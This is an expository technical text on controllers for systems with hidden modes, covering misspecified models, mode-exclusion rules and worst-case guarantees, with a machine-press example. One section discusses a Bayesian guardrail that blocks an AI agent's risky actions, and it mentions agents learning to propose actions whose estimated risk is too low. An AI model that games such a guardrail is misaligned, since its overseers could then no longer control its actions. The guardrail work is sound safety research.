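For the probability of an accident over a limited period, it can be simpler to compare whole histories, an alternative that Demirci and colleagues mention. Imagine generating one history from each model side by side, with the same controller in both. One can arrange for the initial modes to agree except with probability $d$, each mode change except with probability $d_M$, and each reading except with probability $d_O$. While the histories agree, the controller takes the same actions in both. If the accident risks in each mode are correct, the promised and actual accident probabilities over $n$ cycles therefore differ by at most

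$$d+n\,(d_M+d_O).$$

This bound holds for fixed modes and for any policy, including one based on wrong beliefs, but it grows with every cycle. If the error in the alarm rates is 0.01, the bound on the difference is 0.5 after 50 cycles.

### Modes with the wrong duration

A model can have the right average switching rate and still be wrong about when switches happen. If a mode ends with probability $\rho$ at each step, its duration follows a geometric distribution, and it lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability $(1-\rho)^{k-1}\rho$. The most likely duration is a single step, and the chance that the mode ends at the next step doesn't depend on how long it has lasted.

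Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, object to this assumption in the lift example. A lift controller may make a decision every second, while a rush hour lasts for hours. Modellers usually choose a very small switching probability, but that corrects only the average duration. If the morning rush lasts two hours on average, a geometric model gives it an 8% chance of ending within ten minutes and a 14% chance of lasting more than four hours.

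Their alternative is a semi-Markov model, in which each new mode comes with a randomly drawn duration from any chosen distribution. The agent sees neither the mode nor the time remaining, so its belief covers both. Let $b(e,h)$ be the probability that the mode is $e$ and will last $h$ more steps after the present one. Let $P_e(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability in mode $e$ of the state change just observed, and let $q_{fe}(k)$ be the probability that mode $e$ lasts $k$ steps when it follows mode $f$. Then

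$$b_{\text{new}}(e,h)\propto P_e(s'\mid s,a)\,b(e,h+1)+\sum_f P_f(s'\mid s,a)\,b(f,0)\,M(f,e)\,q_{fe}(h+1).$$

The first term covers a mode that continues with one fewer step remaining. The sum covers modes that have just ended and been replaced by $e$.

Durations matter for a press whose parts wear out. Suppose a bearing always fails between cycles 901 and 1,100, with each cycle equally likely. The true chance of a fault is zero for the first 900 cycles, then 0.5% at cycle 901, 1% at cycle 1,000 and 100% at cycle 1,100 if the bearing has survived that long. A geometric model with the same average lifetime uses 0.1% at every cycle, so it gives alarms too much weight while the bearing is new and too little once failure is due.

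Hadoux and colleagues prove that a hidden-mode MDP can represent any semi-Markov model by using a separate copy of each mode for each remaining duration. The number of modes can become very large, and it is infinite if durations have no upper limit. Because of this construction, a wrong duration model can also be described as an incomplete list of modes.

The same construction shows why the bounds on model error give little help here. The copy of the normal mode with no cycles left becomes faulty with certainty, while the geometric model gives this a probability of 0.001, so $d_M$ is at least 0.999. The countdown is also deterministic, so copies with different numbers of cycles left share no next mode. This makes $D(M)$ zero and $\kappa$ at least 1, so the long-run bounds do not apply.

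### Learning the switching probabilities

An agent with a wrong model can use its data to estimate a new one. *Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) analyses this for a bandit problem in which a hidden mode determines every action's reward probabilities. The mode follows a Markov chain that the actions do not affect. The agent knows how many modes there are but has to learn the switching and reward probabilities.

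The algorithm works in episodes. Each begins with a fixed number of steps in which the agent chooses actions at random. The record of these steps follows an ordinary hidden Markov model, and a method based on correlations between successive observations can estimate its parameters. The method has a known error bound, but the bound does not cover data collected by a policy that depends on the belief. After the random steps, the agent re-estimates the model from all the random phases so far and uses the new estimates to recalculate its current belief from the whole record. It then chooses the most favourable model within the margin of error and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends.

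Zhou and colleagues bound the error in the recalculated belief by a constant times the error in the estimated reward probabilities plus another constant times the error in the estimated switching probabilities. The bound holds at every time and for every record, but the second constant grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest switching probability. With the usual alarm rates and a true switching probability of 0.1, an error of 0.001 in each direction gives a bound of about 6.5 on the total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. The direct log-odds calculation for the same error gave 0.014.

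Regret measures performance as the difference between the agent's total reward and that of an ideal agent that knows all the probabilities but not the current mode. After $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T}$, with high probability. After $k$ episodes, the estimation error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The algorithm follows its policy for a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, so each episode adds a roughly constant amount of regret. The number of episodes in $T$ steps is roughly proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

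The average loss per step therefore goes to zero, but reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Zhou and colleagues note that the known lower bound on regret is only of order $\sqrt{T}$, and they attribute the gap mainly to the separate random phases. Their analysis also assumes that the agent can find the most favourable model and its best policy, but no efficient general method for doing this is known.

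The theorem requires every switching probability to be positive, so it excludes permanent faults. It also covers only total reward. On a press where some actions are dangerous, choosing actions at random would cause accidents even if regret were low.

### A mode missing from the list

The agent cannot estimate the properties of a mode it has never considered. If such a mode is in force, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed modes. Which of them gains depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If observations have true probabilities $P(o)$ and a listed mode $e$ gives them probabilities $O_e(o)$, the divergence is

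$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,O_e)=\sum_o P(o)\,\log\frac{P(o)}{O_e(o)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the listed mode rules out an observation that actually occurs.

Each independent reading $o$ changes the log-odds of mode $e$ against mode $f$ by $\log(O_e(o)/O_f(o))$, and the average change is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,O_f)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,O_e)$. If the list of modes is fixed and finite, then by the law of large numbers the belief moves towards the mode with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,O_e)$, provided there is only one.

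Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proves that, under certain conditions, the belief eventually concentrates on a set of possibilities that depends on the model, the support of the prior and the true distribution. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is incorrect, and the belief need not settle on any fixed distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the belief does settle on a single value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the theory to very large families of distributions and show that the belief concentrates near those with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

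Suppose the press has a loose guard, which is not on the controller's list. The guard rattles, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.4 in every cycle. The divergence from this rate is 0.105 for the normal mode and 0.382 for the faulty one. The count of net alarms falls by 0.2 per cycle on average. After 100 cycles, a controller with a prior of 0.1 typically has a belief of about $10^{-13}$ in a fault, even though the alarm sounds twice as often as on a normal press.

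If the alarm rate is 0.5, the two divergences are equal and the net count has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still moves away from zero by chance, typically by about 100 in either direction after 10,000 cycles. At that point, a controller that started with even odds and kept observing has only about a 2% chance of holding a belief between 1% and 99%. At most times it is nearly certain of one mode, although neither is correct, and the mode it favors changes as the count moves back and forth.

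The next table gives the accident probability if the controller assumes a fixed mode and shuts down when its belief in a fault reaches one half. Each cycle with a loose guard carries a 1% risk of an accident, the same as a cycle on a faulty press.

| Alarm rate with a loose guard | Average change in net alarms per cycle | Accident probability, prior 0.1 | Accident probability, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
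| 0.4 | −0.2 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 8.7% | 20% |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | 3.3% | 8.0% |

In the last row, the loose guard produces the same alarm rate as the listed fault, and the controller responds correctly for the wrong reason. In the first row, the loose guard produces readings similar to those of the normal mode, but it is dangerous like the faulty mode. The divergence misses this danger because it measures only the readings.

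Allowing for switching also helps here. If the controller assumes a 1% chance of a fault per cycle, three alarms in a row are enough to make it shut the press down. An alarm rate of 0.4 produces such a run within about 24 cycles on average, and the accident probability is then below 22%.

### Policies that sustain wrong beliefs

When actions affect the observations, the listed mode nearest the truth can depend on what the agent does. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo analyse this in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Their agent has a set of possible transition models, which need not include the true one. In equilibrium, its policy is optimal for its belief, and its belief gives weight only to the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. This divergence is averaged over state-action pairs, weighted by how often each occurs under the policy. They give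 conditions under which a Bayesian agent whose behaviour settles down must end up in such an equilibrium.

The two-speed press from the earlier example can have more than one. Its controller runs the press slowly when its belief in a fault is above 0.2. This time the alarm works at both speeds, and a loose guard is as dangerous as a fault.

| Mode | Alarm rate at full speed | Alarm rate at slow speed |
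|---|---|---|
| Normal (listed) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Faulty (listed) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Loose guard (not listed) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At full speed, a rate of 0.4 is closer to the normal mode's rate, so the controller becomes more confident that the press is normal and keeps running at full speed. At slow speed, 0.4 is closer to the faulty mode's rate, so the controller becomes more confident of a fault and keeps running slowly. Because each policy produces evidence that supports it, the prior and the first few readings determine which one lasts. The slow policy earns 1 unit per cycle, while the fast one earns 2 but loses 5 on average to accidents.

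In either equilibrium, the controller predicts the wrong alarm rate forever, even though it has plenty of evidence. This is unlike the earlier case of incomplete learning, where the controller predicted its readings correctly but lacked evidence.

A stable outcome of this kind does not always exist. If the loose guard set off the alarm with probability 0.6 at full speed and 0.2 at slow speed, the controller's estimated probability of a fault would rise at full speed and fall at slow speed, so the controller would alternate between the two speeds indefinitely.

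### Checking predictions against observations

A wrong model often predicts the wrong frequencies, so a designer can add a check outside the belief update. A controller that assigns probability 1 to the normal mode predicts about 20 alarms in 100 cycles, with a standard deviation of 4. It could stop the press and call a technician whenever it counts 33 or more. A normal press would fail this check 0.16% of the time, while a press with a loose guard and an alarm rate of 0.4 would fail it about 94% of the time. Bayes' rule cannot provide this check by itself, because it only compares the listed modes with one another.

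But the check may come too late. At a 1% risk per cycle, the chance of an accident within those 100 cycles is 63%. Checking after 36 cycles would reduce this to 30%, but the expected excess of alarms would then be only three standard deviations, so a threshold of three standard deviations would miss the loose guard about half the time. Lower thresholds and more frequent checks detect problems sooner but also stop more presses that are working normally.

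A check on the overall alarm frequency can also miss a wrong model. Suppose the controller assumes that a normal press becomes faulty with probability 0.05 per cycle and that a faulty one recovers with probability 0.10. It then expects the press to be faulty a third of the time and the alarm to sound in 40% of all cycles. A loose guard with a constant alarm rate of 0.4 produces the same overall frequency, so only the pattern of alarms over time differs. Under the assumed model, the alarm sounds in both of two successive cycles 23% of the time, compared with 16% for the loose guard.

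With enough data, the check will also reject models whose errors are harmless. If the true alarm rate on a normal press is 0.21 instead of 0.20, the expected excess reaches three standard deviations after 14,400 cycles, although the controller's decisions would hardly change. A failed check therefore shows that the model is wrong, but the designer still has to find out how it is wrong and whether the error affects the controller's decisions.

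The controller also cannot check predictions about actions it never takes. If the loose guard does not rattle, the alarm sounds with probability 0.2, just as on a normal press, so no check on the alarm readings can detect the danger, however long the record. The press would need another sensor, such as a switch on the guard.

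## Guarantees that rest on the set of modes not yet ruled out

The bounds so far depend on how far the agent's prior or model is from the true one. A controller can avoid much of this dependence by using observations only to rule out modes and taking only actions that are safe in every mode that remains. Its guarantee then covers all the remaining modes, regardless of which is most probable, but depends on the exclusion rule not ruling out the true mode.

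### Modes that could not have produced the record

The strictest rule excludes a mode only if the record would be impossible in it. Verma and Del Vecchio (2011), in *Safety control of hidden mode hybrid systems*, apply this rule to two cars approaching a junction on crossing paths. One car is autonomous and must avoid a collision. The other has a human driver and does not communicate. Roadside sensors report the human-driven car's position and speed, but the autonomous car cannot see its mode, which is accelerating, coasting or braking. Each mode has a nominal acceleration, and the true acceleration can differ from it by at most a fixed amount.

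Suppose the nominal acceleration is 1.5 metres per second squared when a driver is accelerating, 0 when coasting and −1.5 when braking, and the true acceleration can differ from these values by at most 1. It is then between 0.5 and 2.5 for an accelerating car, between −1 and 1 for a coasting car, and between −2.5 and −0.5 for a braking car. In Verma and Del Vecchio's model, the driver can go from accelerating to coasting and from coasting to braking, but not back. An average acceleration of −0.7 over the last second therefore proves that the driver is no longer accelerating, and an average below −1 proves that he is braking. A high average doesn't rule out any mode, because the driver may change mode at any moment.

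The remaining modes determine what the autonomous car may do. Say it is 40 metres from the crossing at 15 metres per second and needs to travel 55 metres to clear it, which takes 3.7 seconds at constant speed. The other car is also 40 metres away, at 10 metres per second. It could arrive in as little as 2.9 seconds if the driver is accelerating, 3.4 seconds if he is coasting and 4.5 seconds if he is braking. Unless the autonomous car speeds up, it can safely go first only after it has ruled out accelerating and coasting. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it has about 1.2 seconds to collect the evidence before it must start braking.

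Verma and Del Vecchio compute such limits in advance. For each set of modes, they define a capture set, which contains the positions and speeds from which no controller can guarantee avoiding a collision in every mode of the set. They work backwards from the collision region, adding each state from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance in some remaining mode can bring the system into the region found so far. They repeat this until the region stops growing. The process does not always end, but they give conditions under which it does.

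The controller may take any action while the system is outside the capture set. At the set's edge, it may take only actions that keep the system outside under every remaining mode and every permitted disturbance. When the controller excludes a mode, the new capture set lies inside the old one, so a system that was safe before is still safe.

The proof requires only that the set of remaining modes always contain the true one. Even a controller that never excluded a mode would be safe, although it would brake more often. Under further assumptions, including one about how well the observations can distinguish the modes, Verma and Del Vecchio show that their method finds the smallest possible capture sets. In that case, the most damaging disturbance keeps the controller as uncertain as possible about the mode.

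In *Belief-prefix Control for Autonomously Dodging Switching Disturbances*, Rutledge and Ozay apply the same exclusion rule to whole sequences of modes. They study linear systems in which the mode determines the range of the disturbance, such as a drone in wind that may gust. The designer lists the sequences that could occur over a fixed number of steps. Only one sequence is in force throughout, so the controller can exclude a sequence permanently, as it would a fixed mode, even though the modes within the sequence change. Each sequence has a set of linear inequalities that describes every record it could produce, and the controller tests the sequence by checking whether the observed record satisfies them.

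They call the set of remaining sequences a belief, although it contains no probabilities. In one example, a point moves one unit up, right, down or left at each step, according to the mode. It follows one of three sequences: up, up, right, down; up, right, right, left; or up, right, left, down. All three begin with up. If the second move is also up, only the first sequence remains. If it is right, the other two remain until the third move separates them. A belief graph records these possibilities before the system starts. Here it has seven nodes, one for each belief the controller could hold at each time.

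A linear program then computes a feedback rule for each path through the graph. Two paths must use the same rule until they separate, because the controller cannot tell them apart before then. At the end of each path, the rule must bring the system to its target only for the sequences that remain. This can succeed where a single rule for the widest possible disturbance would fail. But the algorithm that builds the graph searches all subsets of the remaining sequences, which double in number with each added sequence. A gust that could start at any of 20 steps gives 20 sequences and more than a million subsets.

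### Planning with the support alone

In a POMDP, the support of a belief is the set of states that the record leaves possible. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) consider an agent that must reach a goal with probability one and have an accident with probability zero. For this task, two beliefs with the same support are equivalent. If an event has probability zero or one on average over a belief, it has the same probability from every state in the support, and so under any other belief with that support. Priors of 0.1 and 0.001 for a fault therefore lead to the same set of safe policies.

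This replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite set of supports. An action leads from one support to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second, however small the probability. The winning region, as Junges and colleagues call it, is the set of supports from which the agent can succeed. A shield blocks every action that could take the agent out of this region, and a learning agent can explore freely using the actions that remain.

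Suppose a press is either normal or faulty, and its mode never changes. Running a faulty press at full speed can cause an accident, but the operator can dismantle the press without risk to learn its mode. While both modes are possible, the shield blocks full speed but allows dismantling. If dismantling shows that the press is normal, the shield allows full speed from then on.

The shield depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the fault rate, the accident rate or the alarm rates cannot make it unsafe unless the designer gives probability zero to something that can happen. However, the shield can be hard to compute. A POMDP with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ supports, and the decision problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every known general algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. There are fewer supports when only the mode is hidden. With $N$ visible states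 and $M$ modes, there are at most $N(2^M-1)$ supports, or 1,023 for each visible state if there are ten modes.

Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports by using a solver for logical formulas to search for simple policies that lead to supports already known to be winning. They then add the newly found supports to the winning set and repeat the search. Every support found is safe, but the search may miss some winning ones unless it also considers policies with more memory. They report that the method works on models with billions of supports.

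All these methods rule out a mode only when the observations so far would be impossible in that mode. The cars' accelerations have strict limits, so some observations can rule out a mode. Both readings of the vibration alarm are possible in both modes, so a fault is still possible even after a thousand quiet readings, and a controller designed to allow no risk would run the press slowly forever.

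### Excluding modes on evidence

A controller can instead exclude a mode when the record makes it sufficiently improbable, but this carries a small chance of excluding the true mode. One such rule drops a mode when its current probability falls below a fraction $a$ of its prior probability. If the mode is fixed and its observation model is correct, the probability that this rule ever drops the true mode is at most $a$, for any positive prior and any policy.

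To prove this, let $e$ be the true mode, and consider the ratio of its prior to its current probability,

$$R_n=\frac{b_0(e)}{b_n(e)} .$$

The ratio starts at 1. Before the next observation, the agent gives each possible reading $o$ the probability $m(o)=\sum_f b_n(f)\,O_f(o)$. If the reading is $o$, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of $e$ by $O_e(o)/m(o)$, and so it multiplies $R_n$ by $m(o)/O_e(o)$. In the true mode, this reading occurs with probability $O_e(o)$. The average multiplier is therefore

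$$\sum_o O_e(o)\,\frac{m(o)}{O_e(o)}=\sum_o m(o)=1 .$$

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. (If the agent gives some probability to readings that cannot occur in the true mode, the sum over the possible readings is below 1, and the ratio falls on average. The rest of the proof still works.)

By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $a$ of ever reaching $1/a$. To see why, suppose a gambler starts a fair game with 1 unit and plans to stop when he has 20. His expected holding can never exceed 1 unit, so he can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. The rule drops the true mode only if $b_n(e)<a\,b_0(e)$, which means that $R_n$ has exceeded $1/a$.

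The average multiplier is 1 whatever action the agent has just taken, provided $O_e$ and $m$ are the probabilities for that action. The agent may therefore choose its actions by any rule based on the record. The observations need not be independent. The inequality covers all times at once, so the agent can check after every reading without increasing the error. A long list of modes requires no correction, because only the ratio for the true mode matters.

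Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove this result in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* and call $R_n$ the prior-posterior ratio. They use it to estimate fixed quantities such as the number of green balls in an urn. In one run with 650 green and 350 red balls, every composition the rule had not excluded at $a=0.05$ after 61 draws had a green majority. They call the prior a "working" prior because it need not express anyone's beliefs. The rule excludes wrong values sooner with an accurate prior and later with a very inaccurate one, but the error limit holds in both cases.

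### The alarm with a 5% error limit

The earlier fixed-mode press can run at a safe slow speed, which earns 1 unit per cycle, or at full speed, which earns 2 but risks an accident if the press is faulty. This time the alarm has its usual rates of 0.2 and 0.8 at both speeds. The controller runs the press slowly until it has excluded a fault, using $a=0.05$.

Each net quiet reading divides the odds of a fault by 4. If the prior is 0.1, the probability of a fault falls to 6.9% of its prior value after two net quiet readings and to 1.7% after three. If the prior is 0.001, the figures are 6.3% and 1.6%. The controller therefore drops the faulty mode after three net quiet readings for any prior below about 0.7, including these two.

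On a faulty press, the gambler's ruin formula gives a chance of $(1/4)^3$, or 1/64, of ever reaching three net quiet readings. The rule therefore drops the true mode about 1.6% of the time. This is well below the 5% limit because the third net quiet reading raises the ratio from about 15 to about 60, past the threshold of 20. Since slow running is safe, a faulty press can have an accident only after this mistake, so its accident probability is at most 1.6%, however long it runs.

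The drawback is that the controller runs every normal press slowly at first. On a normal press, the count of net quiet readings grows by 0.6 per cycle, so the controller runs slowly for 3/0.6, or 5, cycles on average and earns 5 units less than it could have. A stricter limit reduces earnings only a little further, as the next table shows for a prior of 0.1.

| Error limit $a$ | Net quiet readings needed | Mean slow cycles on a normal press | Chance of dropping a true fault |
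|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.39% |
| 0.001 | 6 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 11 | 18.3 | 0.00002% |

The prior still affects the length of the delay. With a prior of 0.999 for a fault, the controller needs eight net quiet readings at $a=0.05$, which take about 13 cycles on a normal press. In general, the evidence for the true mode must exceed the sum of $\log(1/a)$ and the logarithm of one over the true mode's prior probability.

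The controller can also return a ruled-out mode to the set if its probability recovers. This doesn't affect the error limit, which already covers every moment when the true mode could be outside the set. After an unlucky start on a faulty press, the count soon returns to the alarm side and the controller slows down again. This reduces the faulty press's accident probability from 1.6% to about 0.035%, while a normal press spends about 5.6 cycles at slow speed instead of 5.

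The controller that looks one cycle ahead runs slowly only when its belief in a fault exceeds 0.2. With a prior of 0.001, it starts every press at full speed, so a faulty press has about a 7% chance of an accident. The exclusion rule with readmission reduces this risk by a factor of 200. Compared with that controller, it gains about 29 units on each faulty press and loses about 5.6 on each normal one, so it does better on average only if at least 16% of presses are faulty. Below that rate, the reason to use it is its guarantee for every mode.

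### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same martingale to design a guardrail that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. It replaces modes with theories. Each theory is a complete probabilistic model of the observations, together with a probability that each action causes harm. The list of theories may be infinite. The guardrail measures an action's risk by the highest harm probability that the action has under any theory that is still plausible.

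To find the plausible theories, it ranks them all from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if the theory's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha<\delta\times(\text{prior probability of the true theory}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The true probability of harm is then never above the guardrail's estimate.

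The condition on $\alpha$ is a substantial assumption, because the true theory must be on the list with a positive prior, and the designer must know a lower bound on that prior without knowing which theory is true. On the press, with a prior of 0.001 for a fault and $\delta=0.05$, she has to set $\alpha$ below 0.00005. If she chose 0.01 instead, the guardrail would rule out a fault and allow full speed before the first reading. With $\alpha$ just below its limit, the guardrail requires three net quiet readings, the same number as before.

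A rule that compares each mode with its own prior does not need this lower limit, and it is easier to apply correctly when the list of modes is short. On an infinite list, however, the rule starts with every mode in the set and may always keep infinitely many, including some in which almost any action is harmful, whereas the ranked set is always finite.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs no ranking. It is the largest product of a theory's current probability and its harm probability, divided by $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory. This bound can be very loose. Before the first reading on a press with a fault prior of 0.1, the bound on the risk of a full-speed cycle is 20%, although the true risk is at most 1%.

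The test of the guardrails used a simulated bandit problem with ten actions. The average reward of each action depended on a hidden list of ten bits, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent favored actions with high expected rewards, so its objective conflicted with safety.

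With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Between these extremes, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm probability over the belief, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. A 95% guarantee in this problem requires $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but gives little reason to expect the theorem to produce a useful guardrail when there are many theories and little time to exclude them.

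The experiment also shows that limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high risk over the whole task. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of one. If every action had that risk, 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion. On the press, the exclusion rule limits the risk over the whole period because slow running is safe. If slow running carried some risk, the designer would have to add that risk, totaled over all the cycles, to $a$.

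The controller can also stay cautious forever. Suppose the designer includes the loose guard that does not rattle among the possible modes. The controller cannot use the alarm to tell this mode from a normal press, so on a normal press it keeps both modes and never runs at full speed. The same happens if running slowly silences the alarm, as in the earlier example of incomplete learning. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might reduce it.

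### Where the error limit fails

The martingale argument gives a guarantee only if the true mode is on the list, its observation model is correct, and the environment stays in that mode.

If the dangerous loose guard is again missing from the list and sets off the alarm with probability 0.4, the controller is certain to drop the faulty mode eventually, after 15 cycles on average, and then runs a dangerous press at full speed. If the loose guard sets off the alarm with probability 0.6, the controller drops the faulty mode 30% of the time. In both cases, the 5% limit still holds for the listed modes, but none of them is the true one.

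If the controller drops modes permanently, an empty set is evidence that the model is wrong, because the probability of dropping both listed modes is at most 5% when one of them is true. With a fault prior of 0.1, the controller drops the normal mode after four net alarms. A loose guard with an alarm rate of 0.5 is certain to empty the set eventually, but one with a rate of 0.4 empties it only 20% of the time. In either case, the press may run at full speed for many cycles before the set empties.

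A wrong observation model can invalidate the limit even if the list of modes is complete. If the controller assumes alarm rates of 0.2 and 0.8 but the true rates are 0.4 and 0.6, it still drops the faulty mode after three net quiet readings. It then makes this mistake on a faulty press with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, which is six times the limit. With the correct rates, the rule would require eight net quiet readings and make the mistake 3.9% of the time, but it would run a normal press slowly for about 40 cycles.

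A designer who is unsure how accurate the sensor is can make cautious assumptions. Suppose she knows only that the alarm sounds on a faulty press with a probability of at least 0.6. If she assumes 0.4 for a normal press and 0.6 for a faulty one, the average multiplier of the ratio on a faulty press is at most 1 for any true rate of 0.6 or more, so the 5% limit still holds. If the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8, these assumptions lengthen the slow period on a normal press from 5 to about 13 cycles. Methods that exclude a mode only when it makes the observations impossible allow a similar precaution. In the junction example, the designer can widen the range of accelerations assumed for each mode, although the controller couldn't exclude any mode if the ranges overlapped completely.

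Errors in the calculation itself are harder to bound. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. They leave open how to correct for estimation errors and how to prevent an agent from learning to propose actions whose estimated risk is too low.

Mode switching causes the most serious difficulty on the press. A controller that never readmits a mode runs at full speed indefinitely if a fault develops after it has ruled out the faulty mode. One that readmits modes reacts about as slowly as the earlier controller that assumed a fixed mode, and after 100 normal cycles, the probability of an accident before it slows down is 62%.

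The designer could restore the theorem by treating each possible history of the press as a separate fixed mode, as Rutledge and Ozay do with their sequences. But at every cycle, there is a history in which the fault starts in the next cycle. That history has so far predicted the same readings as one with no fault, so the controller cannot exclude it while the press seems normal, and has to run the press slowly forever. Verma and Del Vecchio's method has the same result here, because it also keeps every mode that could arise from a remaining one. In their junction example, excluding a mode is useful because a driver who has started braking never accelerates again.

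A less cautious alternative is to list whole switching models as theories and use each one to calculate the current probability of a fault. After a long run of quiet readings, a theory with a 1% chance of a fault per cycle gives a probability of about 1.3% that the press is faulty in the next cycle. The risk of one cycle at full speed is then about 0.013%, and the controller can compare the highest such risk among the remaining theories with its limit. The designer no longer needs to know the true fault rate, as long as it is on the list. But each theory averages over when the fault starts, so the guarantee no longer covers every possible starting time separately.

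## Guarantees against the worst prior

The exclusion rules protect an agent in every mode that they have not yet ruled out. A designer can also obtain an every-mode guarantee without ruling anything out, by choosing the policy whose result in its own worst mode is as good as possible. Bordais and Raskin connect this choice to planning with a prior in multi-environment MDPs. Let $P_e(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds in mode $e$. The prior value and the worst-mode value are

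$$V(b)=\sup_\pi \sum_e b(e)\,P_e(\pi),\qquad W=\sup_\pi \min_e P_e(\pi),$$

where "sup" means the highest level that policies can reach or approach. Success can mean reaching a goal, avoiding accidents forever, or meeting any other parity objective, a class of conditions on the states that the system visits infinitely often.

### When the weights of the prior matter

If the prior gives every mode some weight, a policy succeeds with probability one on average exactly when it succeeds with probability one in every mode. Bordais and Raskin show that the average and every-mode guarantees also agree when policies can only get arbitrarily close to probability one. The card game with unlimited draws is an example. If the player draws until one card has appeared seven times more often than the other, and then guesses that card, she is wrong one time in 129, whichever card is duplicated, and needs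 about 21 draws on average. Waiting for a larger lead can bring the chance of error as close to zero as she likes, but never to zero.

Below probability one, the weights matter, but only gradually. Bordais and Raskin prove that

$$|V(b)-V(b')|\le d(b,b').$$

When the prior changes, a fixed policy's average success probability changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new priors, by the same argument as for accident probabilities. $V$ is the highest of these averages at each prior, so the same bound applies to it. But the best policy can change abruptly, and so can its success probability in a particular mode.

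### The card game with one draw

In one example, Bordais and Raskin make the player guess after a single draw, with both cards equally likely to be the duplicated one. The following variant keeps the single draw but uses the prior (1/4, 3/4) from their belief-update example, where 3/4 is the probability that card 2 is duplicated. The variant's results are calculated directly.

| Policy | Wins if card 1 is duplicated | Wins if card 2 is duplicated | Average, prior (1/4, 3/4) | Average, prior (1/3, 2/3) |
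|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess card 1 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Always guess card 2 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Guess the card drawn | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Under the prior (1/4, 3/4), the best policy is always to guess card 2, because even after drawing card 1, the player believes with probability 3/5 that card 2 is duplicated. This policy wins three-quarters of games on average under this prior, but it never wins when card 1 is duplicated. Guessing the card drawn wins two-thirds of games on average with either deck.

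If $x$ is the prior probability that card 1 is duplicated, the prior value is the largest of $x$, $1-x$ and 2/3. Its minimum is 2/3, which it takes at every $x$ from 1/3 to 2/3. The worst-mode value is also 2/3, and guessing the card drawn achieves it.

Solving the ordinary planning problem for a worst prior, meaning one with the lowest prior value, may not produce the robust policy. For example, (1/3, 2/3) is a worst prior, and the second and third policies tie there at 66.7%. After drawing card 1, the player has even odds, so either guess is optimal. If her software breaks the tie in favour of card 2, the resulting policy is optimal for a worst prior but never wins in the first mode.

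In this game, the designer could avoid the tie by using equal probabilities, under which guessing the card drawn is the only best policy. That does not always work. Raskin describes a problem with two actions, where the first reaches the goal only in one mode and the second only in the other. Each action always fails in one of the modes, while choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time in both. The worst prior gives the modes equal weight, and under it both actions and the coin toss are tied. For any given prior, some deterministic policy is optimal, but a planner that searches only deterministic policies would never find the coin toss, which is the robust policy here.

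Conversely, the robust policy is one of the optimal policies at a worst prior. It achieves the worst-mode value $W$, so it averages at least $W$ under any prior, and no policy can average more than $W$ at a worst prior.

### Why the worst mode and the worst prior give the same value

This last step uses Bordais and Raskin's main result on the two values,

$$W=\inf_b V(b).$$

One half of it is immediate. An every-mode guarantee also holds on average under any prior, so $W$ can't exceed any prior value.

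The other half uses a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the mode. The adversary may choose at random, and his probabilities then act as a prior $b$. If he announces them first, the agent replies with the best policy for that prior and achieves $V(b)$, so he picks the prior with the lowest value. If the agent announces her policy first, he picks the worst mode for it and she achieves $W$. By a generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem, the agent achieves the same value whoever announces first, provided the list of modes is finite and both players may randomise.

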